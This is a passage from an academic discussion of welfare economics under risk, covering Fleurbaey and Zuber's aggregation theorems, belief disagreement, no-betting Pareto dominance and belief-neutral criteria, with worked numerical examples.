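Unlike in Harsanyi's own theorem, people's dislike of risk doesn't determine the planner's dislike of inequality, because the planner accounts for inequality before taking the sum. Theorem 1 would still hold if the planner replaced the square-root inequality function with a more or less egalitarian one.

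If everyone has the same risk attitude, they all find the equalised prospect as good as the same sure level, so the weights make no difference. If everyone is also risk-neutral, the formula reduces to the one Fleurbaey derived earlier.

Fleurbaey and Zuber use a model to show what this separation changes. In the model, the present generation can pay a tax that makes a catastrophe for the next generation less likely. Suppose the generations are the same size, everyone is risk-neutral, the planner uses the square-root inequality function, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1.

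| Present generation | Next generation, normally | Next generation, after a catastrophe | Most the planner would tax each person now to cut the probability by one point | The same for a planner who adds up expected levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the victims of the catastrophe would be the worst-off people in the table, so the egalitarian planner pays more to protect them. In the second row, the taxpayers are already as badly off as the victims would be, so this planner pays less. A planner who adds up expected levels ignores this difference between the rows. Giving everyone a more risk-averse utility function would take it into account, but it would also change how the planner treats gambles that create no inequality.

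### Why unanimity counts only under equal risk

The planner in Theorem 1 may override people's unanimous preferences whenever a prospect would leave them unequal. Fleurbaey and Zuber defend this partly by pointing out that it lets the planner care about equality to any degree. An equal-risk prospect creates no inequality, so following people's preferences about it can't conflict with the planner's aversion to inequality.

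They also argue that full ex ante Pareto ignores whether people's fortunes move together. In equal-risk prospects, society faces the same risk as each person, and statewise dominance gives the planner the least guidance. Unanimous preferences therefore matter most for these prospects.

The earlier argument about ignorance supports the same conclusion. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) applies it to gambles that are certain to produce losers who don't yet know they will lose. When everyone wins or loses together, the gamble isn't certain to produce losers, so this reason for overriding people's preferences doesn't apply.

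When everyone shares a risk, bad luck would be a catastrophe for the whole population. Fleurbaey thinks this seems to call for more caution than the individuals themselves would show because people fear that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger later ones. If the table includes the later generations, their harm is already counted, so it seems to give no reason for extra caution as long as the same people exist in every state. This reasoning doesn't cover a catastrophe that prevents later generations from existing, and Fleurbaey and Zuber leave changes in the population as an open question.

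As with Fleurbaey's original formula, a drawback of this method is that people unaffected by a choice can change it. Suppose a third person is at level 144 under both plans in both states. Even if the planner gives this person's risk attitude no weight, F's equivalents become about 113.8 and 44.4, and G's becomes 77.6. With equal weights on Ann and Bob, the planner now needs a probability above 0.499 to prefer F, instead of 0.473. At 0.48, the planner would choose F if only Ann and Bob are included, but G if the third person is too. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that a planner who gives priority to the worst-off has to accept inconsistency, paternalism or this kind of dependence on unaffected people. They find that the dilemma remains even if a person's well-being in one state can depend on what would have happened in the others.

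### When the most cautious person decides

Theorem 1 doesn't fix the weights, and a stronger unanimity requirement might seem a natural way to do so. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider one that they call Pareto for equal or no risk. It also requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences between an equal-risk prospect and a sure outcome that may be unequal. This sounds reasonable because a unanimous preference for the equal-risk prospect is shared by the people who do best in the sure outcome and have most to lose from equality, while a unanimous preference for the sure outcome is shared by the worst-off, who might gain most from the equal-risk prospect.

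But under the requirement, risk attitudes affect the ranking of sure outcomes. A fair coin toss that leaves everyone at 100 or everyone at 16 is worth a sure 49 to Ann and a sure 58 to Bob. Each finds the toss as good as the sure outcome in which Ann has 49 and Bob has 58, so the planner must find them equally good too. Under Theorem 1, the toss has a value of 70 × a₁ + 58 × a₂, so the sure outcome must have the same value. This value is the weighted sum of Ann's utility at 49 and Bob's at 58, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If Ann were risk-neutral, the planner would have to find the toss as good as 58 for both, and so better than the outcome with 49 and 58.

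Fleurbaey and Zuber then add two requirements. One is that people's risk attitudes must not affect how the planner ranks sure outcomes. The other, which they call equity, is that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes an outcome worse, as long as the first doesn't end up worse off than the second.

Suppose one outcome gives Ann a well-being level of 11 and Bob 20, while another gives Ann 10 and Bob 100. Suppose also that Bob's utility always rises one for one with his well-being. Ann's does too above level 11, but it rises 81 times as fast between 10 and 11, and faster still below 10. Equity requires Ann's weight to be at least as large as Bob's, because otherwise a transfer from him to her where both utilities rise one for one could lower the weighted sum of utilities. Moving from the second outcome to the first adds 81 to Ann's utility and takes 80 from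 Bob's, so the planner must prefer the first. Since risk attitudes can't affect the ranking of sure outcomes, the planner must prefer it whatever Ann's real attitude is.

The same construction works for any gain to the worst-off person, however small, and any loss to the others, however large. Under Theorem 2, the planner must therefore rank sure outcomes by the level of the worst-off person alone, a rule known as maximin. For an uncertain prospect, the planner takes the lowest level in each state, finds each person's certainty equivalent for the resulting gamble, and uses the lowest of these, which is the most risk-averse person's. The theorem assumes that one person is at least as cautious as everyone else about every gamble. Without that assumption, the lowest certainty equivalent could belong to different people for different gambles, and no fixed set of weights would fit.

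Under F, the worst-off person has 64 in state one and 4 in state two. The planner evaluates this gamble using the curve of Ann, who is more cautious than Bob, and prefers it to a sure 52 only if state one's probability is above about 0.869. If Ann and Bob shared a probability between 0.606 and 0.869, both would prefer F for themselves, but the planner would still reject it. Most of this gap comes from the maximin rule rather than Ann's caution, since using Bob's curve would lower the planner's cutoff only to 0.8.

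Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique suggest that society should adopt the risk attitude of its least risk-averse member, nearly the opposite of what Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest. The proposals differ because Chambers and Echenique require, among other things, that aggregation reduce risk aversion, while Fleurbaey and Zuber's requirements are about equality among sure outcomes.

Maximin lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to others who are better off, which most people would probably not accept. It also treats two outcomes as equal if the worst-off person is equally well off in both, even if everyone else is much better off in one. For anyone who rejects maximin, Theorem 2 is an impossibility result. Fleurbaey and Zuber say it can be avoided by either returning to the weaker unanimity requirement of Theorem 1 or no longer requiring the planner to maximise an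 expected value.

### Reversals on learning more

If the planner need only satisfy statewise dominance, the stronger unanimity requirement leads to a different third step instead of maximin. The planner finds each person's certainty equivalent for the equalised prospect, then ranks prospects as if these were the levels in a sure outcome. With the square-root inequality function, this planner prefers F if the probability of state one is above about 0.483.

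New information can reverse the planner's ranking, whatever that information is. The following figures fit Fleurbaey and Zuber's example. Three states are equally likely, and within each state everyone has the same level.

| | State one | State two | State three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan H | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Plan K | 0 | 18 | 24 |

One person is so cautious that they value any gamble at its worst possible outcome, and the other is risk-neutral. Plan H is worth 1 to the cautious person and 9 to the other, so the average of the square roots is 2. Plan K is worth 0 to the cautious person and 14 to the other, so the average of the square roots is about 1.87, and the planner prefers H.

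Suppose the planner will learn whether state three is true before choosing. If it is, K gives everyone 24 and H gives them 23, so the planner prefers K. If it isn't, H is worth 1 and 2 (an average square root of 1.21) and K is worth 0 and 9 (an average square root of 1.5), so the planner still prefers K. The planner therefore prefers H now, despite knowing that they will prefer K whatever they learn.

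This can lead to waste. Suppose the planner can commit today to a version of H that gives everyone 0.1 less in every state. The planner still prefers this to K and expects to choose K after waiting, so the planner commits. But everyone would have been better off in every state if the planner had waited and chosen H.

Theorem 1 rules out these reversals because the planner values each prospect by a single expected value. If K is better given state three and better given the other two states, it is better overall. The combinations of requirements have the following consequences.

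| Consistency required of the planner | Unanimous preferences the planner must follow | How the planner combines risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | Between equal-risk prospects | By any ranking of certainty equivalents that rises when they all rise |
| Statewise dominance | Between equal-risk prospects and sure outcomes too | By ranking certainty equivalents like sure outcomes |
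| Expected utility | Between equal-risk prospects | By a weighted sum of expected utilities (Theorem 1) |
| Expected utility, with equity and no influence of risk attitudes on sure outcomes | Between equal-risk prospects and sure outcomes too | By the most cautious person's attitude to the worst-off person's level (Theorem 2) |

### When Ann and Bob disagree about the odds

So far, everyone's expected utility has used the planner's probability. Suppose instead that Ann gives state one a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4. Under F, Ann gets 64 in state one and 36 in state two, which she values the same as a sure 54.8. Bob gets 144 in state one and 4 in state two, which he values the same as a sure 60. Both prefer F to the 52 that G offers them.

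| | Ann's own prospect under F | Bob's own prospect under F | Equalised F, by Ann's curve | Equalised F, by Bob's curve | Planner's choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own beliefs, 0.7 and 0.4 | 54.8 | 60 | | | |
| Linear pool, 0.55 | 50.4 | 81 | 53.3 | 62.2 | F |
| Planner's estimate, 0.45 | 47.6 | 67 | 44.9 | 53.8 | G |

(The first four columns of figures are certainty equivalents.)

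A planner who uses the linear pool chooses F whatever the weights on the two curves. Ann and Bob also want F, but for a different reason. At 0.55, F is no longer a good prospect for Ann herself, and the planner chooses it because the equalised gamble is worth more than 52 by both curves. A planner whose own estimate is 0.45 chooses G, against the wishes of both. At that estimate, F is a good prospect only for Bob, so Ann and Bob would not both want F if they accepted the planner's estimate. Whether this justifies overriding them depends on what the estimate is based on.

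The planner could instead skip the pooling and let Ann and Bob each evaluate the equalised prospect with their own beliefs. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the general procedure still works. The planner replaces each state's outcome with an equalised one, finds everyone's certainty equivalent and ranks the results. Ann values the equalised F at 67.2 and Bob values it at 49.6. Ann favours the equalised F and Bob opposes it, although both want the real F.

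Adding up their expected utilities in this way also mixes beliefs with risk attitudes. Moving from 16 to 100 is worth 60 to Ann and 84 to Bob, so with equal weights the total for a gamble between those amounts depends on 60 × 0.7 + 84 × 0.4 = 75.6. The planner therefore acts as if state one had a probability of 75.6/144, or 0.525, which puts a weight of 0.42 on Ann's belief. For a gamble between 100 and 81, the gains are 10 and 19, and Ann's belief gets a weight of only 0.34. The planner's implied probability changes with the stakes although nobody's beliefs have changed, so the planner isn't maximising expected utility with any single probability.

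### Misleading agreement about a shared risk

Fleurbaey and Zuber give a further reason to settle beliefs first, because agreement can mislead the planner even when everyone faces the same risk. They describe a very cautious person and a risk-neutral one who both prefer an uncertain level of a public good to a certain one. The cautious person agrees only because they think a bad result is very unlikely. The risk-neutral person thinks a bad result is more likely, but still expects the uncertain option to be slightly better on average.

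Suppose these two people, Ann and Bob, are choosing between a public good that will leave everyone at 100 in state one and at 16 in state two, and a sure 49. Ann, who gives state one a probability of 0.7, values the public good at 67.2. Bob, who gives it 0.4, values the public good at 49.6. Both choose the public good. But if Ann shared Bob's belief, she would value it at only 41 and refuse it.

Unlike the people in the bridge case, Ann and Bob rank the outcomes the same way, and both hope for state one. Restricting the Pareto principle to equal-risk prospects removes the conflict over outcomes but not the one between beliefs and caution. The remaining problem is milder, because any shared probability above 0.5 would make both Ann and Bob choose the gamble, whereas no single probability could make the original bridge or the duel attractive to both sides. More generally, if people all prefer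 one equal-risk prospect to another, the preferred prospect must give a higher level in at least one state, and they would still agree if they were all confident enough of that state. The planner can therefore call the agreement misleading only after deciding that Ann is too optimistic, which her preferences alone don't show.

Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that the planner should aggregate beliefs first and preferences afterwards. The probability π in their theorems is then the aggregated belief, and the planner applies Pareto for equal risk only after evaluating everyone's prospects with π. If π is 0.55, the planner must choose the gamble over the sure 49, because both curves still favour it. If π is 0.45, the gamble is worth 44.9 on Ann's curve and 53.8 on Bob's, so Pareto for equal risk does not settle the choice, which then depends on the weights. In a related model by Hayashi and Lombardi,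 the planner's probabilities are also weighted averages of individual beliefs.

The advice avoids a misleading agreement about the odds, but the planner still has to choose between the previous section's methods for aggregating beliefs. The planner must also be able to tell Ann's caution apart from her optimism. Fleurbaey and Zuber call their conclusion tentative, but it seems sound, since otherwise the planner's probability would change with the stakes.

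### Arbitrary weights and scales

When the planner's probability lies between the cutoffs for Ann and Bob, the choice depends on weights that Theorem 1 doesn't determine. Setting the weights equal doesn't settle the choice, because a person's choices determine their utility except for its zero and unit. Ann would make the same choices whether her utility were the square root of her well-being or 20 times that.

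| Ann's utility | With equal weights, the planner prefers F above |
|---|---|
| √x | 0.436 |
| 10 × √x | 0.473 |
| 20 × √x | 0.491 |

At 0.45, the planner chooses F with the first scale and G with the other two, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the planner has chosen a scale.

One could follow Brandl and scale everyone's utility to run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100. If we then rescale both utilities so that Bob's equals his well-being, Ann's is 10 times the square root of hers. If well-being can reach 400, the factor is 20, so the decision between F and G would depend on outcomes that neither plan could bring about.

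Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, describe another option, scaling utilities so that a more risk-averse person has a lower or equal utility at every sure level. This treats risk aversion as a burden, whereas the legal scholar Matthew Adler's scaling makes the more risk-averse person appear better off between two reference levels. More than one scaling satisfies the burden principle. Ann's utility could be 10 × √x − 25, which equals Bob's at level 25 and is lower everywhere else, or 20 × √x − 100, which equals Bob's at 100 and is lower everywhere else. At a probability of 0.48, F ranks higher under the first scaling and G under the second.

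### When risk attitudes can change

Fleurbaey and Zuber's theorems take the population and its preferences as fixed, but a policy may affect how cautious future people are. In their 2020 paper, they show that a planner who compares populations with different risk attitudes can't satisfy three modest requirements at once: statewise dominance, Pareto for equal risk, and a rule that risk attitudes don't matter when there is no risk.

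Suppose everyone in one population has square-root utility and everyone in another is risk-neutral. A fair coin toss leaves everyone at 100 or everyone at 16.

1. If risk attitudes don't matter without risk, a cautious population at 100 is exactly as well off as a risk-neutral one at 100. The same is true at 16 and at 49.
2. By statewise dominance, the toss is therefore equally good for both populations. So is a sure 49.
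3. By Pareto for equal risk, the toss is exactly as good as a sure 49 for the cautious population, and better than a sure 49 for the risk-neutral one, whose certainty equivalent is 58.
4. These judgements contradict each other. The toss would have to be both as good as a sure 49 and better than it.

Dropping statewise dominance would let the planner compare certainty equivalents, but Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is the least attractive response. They imagine an education programme that future people will have to pay for and that will make them less risk-averse. Without it, they have square-root utility and an income of 10,000 or 40,000 with even odds. With it, they are risk-neutral and have 9,000 or 37,000. The programme raises the certainty equivalent from 22,500 to 23,000, so the planner approves it, although it makes people poorer in both states. Once the true state is known, the planner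 will want to cancel it.

A planner who keeps dominance can either let risk attitudes affect the comparison of sure outcomes, which requires choosing a scale for utilities, or apply one curve to everyone regardless of their own risk attitudes. The 2020 paper treats both options as reasonable, but notes that a planner using a risk-neutral curve would greatly overrate risky prospects for very risk-averse people.

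Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, extend the problem to policies that also affect who will exist. If the planner gives up ex ante Pareto, the result is again an expected utility of the equally distributed equivalent, with a utility function they describe as arbitrary. The planner then needs neither weights nor a common scale for Ann's and Bob's utilities, but still has to choose that function. In the choice between F and G, a linear function puts the cutoff at 0.429 and a square root puts it at 0.535.

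## Ranking options without settling on one probability

With equal weights on Ann's and Bob's risk attitudes, the planner chose plan F if the probability of state one was above 0.473 and plan G if it was below. Ann puts the probability of state one at 0.7 and Bob puts it at 0.4, and the planner may have no good reason to pick any particular number between them. The planner can instead look for conclusions that hold over a range of probabilities.

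The table compares the plans when everyone uses the same probability. The utility curves are unchanged. F gives Ann 64 and Bob 144 in state one, and Ann 36 and Bob 4 in state two. G gives each of them 52.

| Probability of state one | Ann's certainty equivalent for F | Bob's certainty equivalent for F | Sum of their utilities under F | The same sum after equalising each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
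| 0.4 | 46.2 | 60 | 128 | 113.6 |
| 0.55 | 50.4 | 81 | 152 | 135.2 |
| 0.65 | 53.3 | 95 | 168 | 149.6 |
| 0.7 | 54.8 | 102 | 176 | 156.8 |
| Plan G, at any probability | 52 | 52 | 124.1 | 124.1 |

### One belief that would justify everyone's choice

A planner who distrusts agreement between people with conflicting beliefs can check whether any shared belief would have led to the same agreement. This is the idea of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A person is involved in a choice between f and g if there is at least one state in which that person isn't indifferent between their outcomes. Option f no-betting-Pareto dominates g if

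- everyone involved prefers f to g, judging by their own beliefs;
- there is some probability distribution at which everyone involved would still prefer f if they all held it.

The distribution in the second condition doesn't have to be anybody's actual belief.

The bridge fails the second condition because the Islanders want it only at probabilities above 0.6 and the Mainlanders only at probabilities below 0.4. F passes because Ann prefers it to G at any probability above about 0.606 and Bob at any probability above 0.343, so both would prefer F at Ann's own belief of 0.7. The version of the bridge in which the Mainlanders lose only 2 from island traffic also passes. Both groups would want that bridge at any probability between 0.6 and 0.75, though not at either group's own belief.

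We can also test the second condition without probabilities. It holds exactly when, for every set of non-negative weights on the people involved that add up to 1, the weighted sum of utilities is higher under f than under g in at least one state. To see why, imagine a game in which one player picks a state, an opponent picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains in that state from f instead of g. A belief that justifies f for everyone is a way of randomising over states that wins on average whichever person the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, such a strategy exists exactly when the first player can beat every randomisation over people that the opponent might announce in advance. Some single state is always a best reply to an announced randomisation, so it is enough to check whether one state gives a higher weighted sum under f, with the opponent's probabilities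 as the weights.

With equal weights, the bridge changes the weighted sum by −1.5 in both states, so it fails. Under F, both Ann and Bob gain in state one, so the sum is higher in that state whatever the weights. Any option that makes everyone involved better off in even one state meets the second condition, so the planner can't use that condition to detect excessive optimism. The public good that Ann wanted only because she was confident of state one passes, since any belief above 0.5 would justify it for both.

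If an option fails, the planner learns only that people's agreement is a poor reason for choosing it, not that the alternative is better.

### Telling bets from insurance

The criterion's name comes from trades like this one. Two risk-neutral traders have a dollar each. One thinks there is a 2/3 probability that oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the probability is 1/3. If they bet their dollars against each other, each expects to end up with $1.33. But at any shared probability their expectations add up to $2, so they can't both expect more than the dollar they started with.

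Gilboa and colleagues prove that no bet passes the test if nobody likes risk and people care only about their own money. They define a bet as an agreed trade that creates no new resources and starts from holdings that are the same in every state. If they shared a belief, people who don't like risk would give up a sure amount only if they expected to gain money, and they can't all expect to gain when the total doesn't grow.

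Other trades between people with different beliefs pass the test. A founder thinks her company has a 0.9 chance of making $10 million. She offers an investor half the profit to put up the $1 million that she would otherwise lose if it failed. The investor is risk-neutral and thinks the chance is only 0.3, but would expect to gain at any probability above 1/6. The deal is worthwhile for both people under either belief, so their disagreement isn't what makes them trade.

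Insurance between two risk-averse people also passes. Suppose they have 100 to share in each of two states, and one holds 80 in state one and 20 in state two, while the other holds the reverse. A trade that leaves each with 60 in their better state and 40 in the other passes, because at a probability of 0.5 it reduces the risk for both. The opposite trade, from 60 and 40 to 80 and 20, fails.

An agreed trade that fails also reveals a difference in belief that a bookmaker could exploit. A bookmaker who knew only the trade and people's utilities could design a bet that some of them would accept from any riskless position. Their exact beliefs would affect only how much they would stake.

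When people have already agreed on a trade, a planner can apply the test without measuring their beliefs, which avoids the difficulties of scoring rules. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator that reviews large trades between institutions such as a pension fund and an investment bank. The regulator would assign each kind of institution a utility function, with a more risk-averse one for the pension fund, and the parties would have to present a single belief under which both gain. They present this as a first step, and they find the case for it strongest when institutions manage other people's money.

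A regulator who adopted the test would have to check which states the parties included when describing their trade. Suppose the bridge example had a third state, in which traffic is balanced and each group gains 10, and both groups were certain that it wouldn't happen. With a belief of 1/2 in the new state and 1/4 in each of the others, each group would expect to gain 4.25, so the bridge would now pass because of a state that neither group believes in. Gilboa and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that their definition requires care in choosing the states.

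Splitting an option into parts can also make it pass the test. Suppose the bridge can be built in two stages whose combined effects equal those of the original option.

| | Traffic mostly from the island | Traffic mostly towards the island | The group gains if traffic from the island has a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, Islanders | 3 | −8 | above 0.727 |
| Stage one, Mainlanders | −1 | 3 | below 0.75 |
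| Stage two, Islanders | 3 | −1 | above 0.25 |
| Stage two, Mainlanders | −8 | 3 | below 0.273 |

Given their beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, both groups want each stage. A belief of 0.74 justifies stage one for both groups, and a belief of 0.26 justifies stage two, so each stage passes the test, but the whole bridge fails it. A planner who approved each stage because it passed would end up with a bridge that lowers the total by 3 in either state.

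### Judging by every mixture of beliefs

Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a stricter approach in 2014, for markets in which people's beliefs differ and may be distorted. The planner puts weights on people's utilities, as Harsanyi's planner does, and prefers f to g if the weighted sum of expected utilities is higher under f whichever person's belief is applied to everyone. Because the sum is linear in the probabilities, it is then also higher under f at every mixture (weighted average) of those beliefs. With two states, the mixtures are all the probabilities from the lowest belief to the highest. Economists call the criterion belief-neutral because the planner doesn't have to decide who is right.

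With equal weights, the bridge has an expected total of −3 at every mixture, so the planner prefers not to build it. This goes further than no-betting Pareto, which gave the planner no reason either to build or to refuse. The result for F and G depends on how the planner treats inequality. A planner who adds up the utilities that Ann and Bob would actually get, as this criterion requires, prefers F whenever the probability exceeds 0.376, and so at every mixture of 0.4 and 0.7. If the planner equalises each state first, as Fleurbaey and Zuber do, the cutoff is 0.473, which lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the planner can't rank the plans. Even without equalising, the planner can't rank them if Ann's weight is more than about twice Bob's.

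Speculative trading is the main application. Suppose two traders have 100 each, both have square-root utility, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning a bet of 96. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 2 = 12.8, against 10 without the bet, so both want it. But one will end up with 196 and the other with 4, so the sum of their utilities will fall from 20 to 16 whoever wins. A planner who weights them equally can reject the bet without judging who is more likely to win. This weakens a standard argument for letting people trade any new financial asset, that only a complete set of markets guarantees ex ante Pareto efficiency. The planner has no reason to value that kind of efficiency if people use the asset mainly to bet against each other.

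A planner who cared mostly about one trader would approve of the bet at some beliefs, so the verdict depends on the weights. Brunnermeier and his co-authors therefore offer a version without weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, at every mixture, some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The alternative may differ from one mixture to the next. If the only choices are to build the bridge or not, the bridge isn't inefficient in this sense, because at a probability of 0.7 the Islanders would be worse off without it. But it is inefficient if the groups can transfer well-being to each other. At 0.8, the Islanders expect 3 from the bridge and the Mainlanders expect −6, so both would be better off without the bridge if the Mainlanders gave the Islanders 4. At 0.2, a transfer in the other direction works. Because the bridge always lowers the total, some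 arrangement without it is better for both groups at every mixture.

Gilboa and colleagues question the restriction to mixtures of people's actual beliefs. In one of their examples, a swap has the following effects.

| | State one | State two | State three | Expected gain, by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's gain | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Bruce's gain | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Amy's belief | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
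| Bruce's belief | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 | |

Amy and Bruce both want the swap, and a shared belief of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 for the three states would justify it for both. No mixture of their own beliefs would, because state two would have to be more likely than state three, and neither of them thinks it is. Gilboa and colleagues argue that if Amy and Bruce disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be, so a belief this close to theirs shouldn't be ruled out. This is a fair point about small differences, but accepting it creates the problem of the third state in the bridge example. A planner who considers only mixtures avoids that problem, because every mixture gives that state a probability of 0.

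Neither approach helps when people have complementary information. In the card example, every mixture of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives the joker a probability of 0.04, so the planner recommends betting against the joker, which is certain to lose.

One person's belief can also prevent the planner from ranking the options. In the version of the bridge with a cutoff of 3/7, suppose everyone's belief lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The planner builds, because the total is positive across that range. If we add one person with a belief of 0.4, the total at that belief is −0.2 and the planner can't rank the options, however many people have beliefs above the cutoff.

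### Letting the planner hold a range of beliefs

Letting individuals and the planner use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones doesn't in itself remove the conflict with ex ante Pareto. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) considers a large family of preferences, including those that judge an option by its lowest expected utility across the plausible probabilities. Suppose that everyone's preferences belong to this family, including the planner's, and that for each individual there are two outcomes between which that individual has a preference and the others are indifferent. The planner can then follow all unanimous preferences, and side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, only if everybody maximises expected utility with the same exact probabilities.

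Sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough, as the bridge illustrates. Suppose both groups find every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, and both judge an option by the most favourable plausible belief. The Islanders then use 0.8 and the Mainlanders use 0.2, so each group values the bridge at 3 and wants it, even though the total is −3 in both states.

Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer therefore restricted the unanimity principle in 2016. In their model, each individual has a single probability distribution, while the planner has a set of distributions and values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set. Under a stronger version of the principle that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applied to agreed odds, the planner's set can contain only weighted averages of the individuals' distributions. Linear pooling is the special case in which the set has one member.

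Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, combine a range of beliefs with a concern for equality. In the ex post version of their rule, the planner values an option at

W(f) = min over σ in S of Σₛ σ(s) × [min over α in Aₛ of Σᵢ αᵢ × uᵢ(s)].

Here uᵢ(s) is person i's utility in state s, on a scale comparable between people. The inner minimum is taken over a permitted set of weights Aₛ, so the state is valued using the weights that make it look worst, which favor the worse off. The outer minimum is taken over the planner's set of beliefs S, so the option is judged by the worst belief in that set. A larger set of weights means more concern for equality, and a larger set of beliefs means more caution.

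These two concerns can favor different options. Suppose one option ensures that exactly one of two people survives a disaster, and chance decides which. The other saves both or neither. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, and both states have a probability of 0.5. With equal weights, each option is worth 0.5 per person. If the planner may put up to 0.7 of the weight on the worse-off person, the first option falls to 0.3 and the second stays at 0.5, so the planner chooses the second. If the weights stay equal but the planner's probability for each state ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the first option stays at 0.5 and the second falls to 0.4, so the planner chooses the first.

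To connect the planner's beliefs to people's, Hayashi and Lombardi adapt a condition that Gayer and colleagues proposed in 2014. The planner must follow a unanimous preference only if everybody would gain under each person's belief. The bridge doesn't meet this condition, because the Mainlanders expect to lose 6 under the Islanders' belief. F doesn't meet it either, because it is worth only 46.2 to Ann under Bob's belief of 0.4. If Bob's belief were 0.65, both would gain under both beliefs and the planner would have to choose F.

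The condition implies that the planner's set S contains only mixtures of people's beliefs. Hayashi and Lombardi count this as an advantage, because the planner can't be more cautious than the range of opinion allows. But the condition also makes the planner's caution depend on disagreement rather than ignorance. If everybody guesses a probability of 0.5, the planner must use exactly 0.5, even if nobody knows much about the event.

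### Why some planners use the overlap and others the whole range

When individuals also have ranges of probabilities, the planner's range depends on which agreements the planner must respect. Suppose Ann finds any probability of state one from 0.5 to 0.7 plausible, and Bob any from 0.4 to 0.6. Each prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability that person finds plausible.

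Danan and his co-authors found that a planner who follows every unanimous preference and counts both people's tastes must use only probabilities in the overlap, here from 0.5 to 0.6. To see why, suppose a choice between a sure 4.5 and a gamble that pays 10 in state one affects only Ann. She prefers the gamble, since it is worth at least 5 to her. Bob is indifferent, so the planner must prefer it too, which rules out any probability below 0.45. Raising the sure amount towards 5 rules out everything below 0.5. Similar gambles on state two that affect only Bob rule out everything above 0.6.

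Danan and his co-authors then considered a planner who must follow unanimous preferences only when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, so Ann's private gamble no longer counts. Suppose instead that the gamble pays both people 10 in state one and the alternative gives both a sure level. They agree on the gamble only if it is better at every probability that either finds plausible, so the sure level must be below 4. Because agreement is now harder to reach, it restricts the planner less, and the planner can use any probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7, the full range of mixtures.

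Fleurbaey and Zuber reach a similarly wide range by another route. In the last part of *Fair management of social risk*, they assume that each person judges an option by the worst belief that person finds plausible. Apart from that, the requirements are close to those that led to maximin, and the planner ranks options by

W(f) = min over q in Q of Σₛ q(s) × ū(lowest level in s).

Q contains every belief that anyone finds plausible, and ū is the most cautious person's utility curve. The maximin planner looks for the lowest certainty equivalent in the population. If everyone is equally cautious, the person with the most pessimistic belief has the lowest one. The proof assumes that, for every set of beliefs in the population, at least one person who holds it has the most cautious curve.

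Suppose the beliefs are the original 0.7 and 0.4, and a third person, Carol, shares Ann's curve and Bob's belief and has at least 64 in every state under both plans. The worst-off person has 64 or 4 under F. This is worth a sure 19.4 at Carol's belief, so the planner picks G. The planner would also pick G under maximin alone, because F is worth only 38.4 even at Ann's belief. The choice of belief matters more when everyone has the same level. A public good that leaves everyone at 100 or at 16 is worth 67.2 at Ann's belief and 41 at Carol's, so the planner chooses a sure 49 instead, although Ann and Bob both prefer the public good.

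Fleurbaey and Zuber explain why their result seems to contradict the one about the overlap. The overlap result concerns only preferences that hold at every belief a person finds plausible, and it comes from a Pareto principle that applies even when an option would leave people unequal. Danan and his co-authors also get the whole range of beliefs when they restrict the principle to shared tastes, which is close in spirit to Fleurbaey and Zuber's restriction to equal risks.

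### When people reserve judgment

People with ranges of beliefs often can't say which of two options is better. Ordinary Pareto principles don't take account of them in that case, because they haven't expressed a preference. Kurata and Nakamura argue that a person who reserves judgment signals some reason not to endorse an option. They study a mirror image of ex ante Pareto, which requires that the planner not find option f at least as good as option g if nobody does.

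In one example, Ann and Bob are politicians comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in state one, and these payoffs are swapped in state two. Both find every probability of state one from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Ann expects 10 from the reform at 0.8, and Bob expects 10 at 0.2, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. The planner therefore can't either. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in both states, so any planner who gives their utilities equal weight must prefer the status quo.

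Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general. Suppose again that each person has a preference between some two outcomes that leave everyone else indifferent. Under the new principle, the planner can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise one person's tastes decide everything, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs. The proof also shows that the planner's range must include the range of everyone whose tastes count, so the planner must be at least as undecided as each of them. Ordinary ex ante Pareto has the reverse effect, keeping the planner's range inside everyone else's.

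They attribute the conflict to spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob share a range of probabilities, but neither supports the status quo, because each relies on a different end of the range. This seems right, and it counts against the principle more than against the planner. Following the principle would stop the planner from preferring the status quo, even though it is better in both states.

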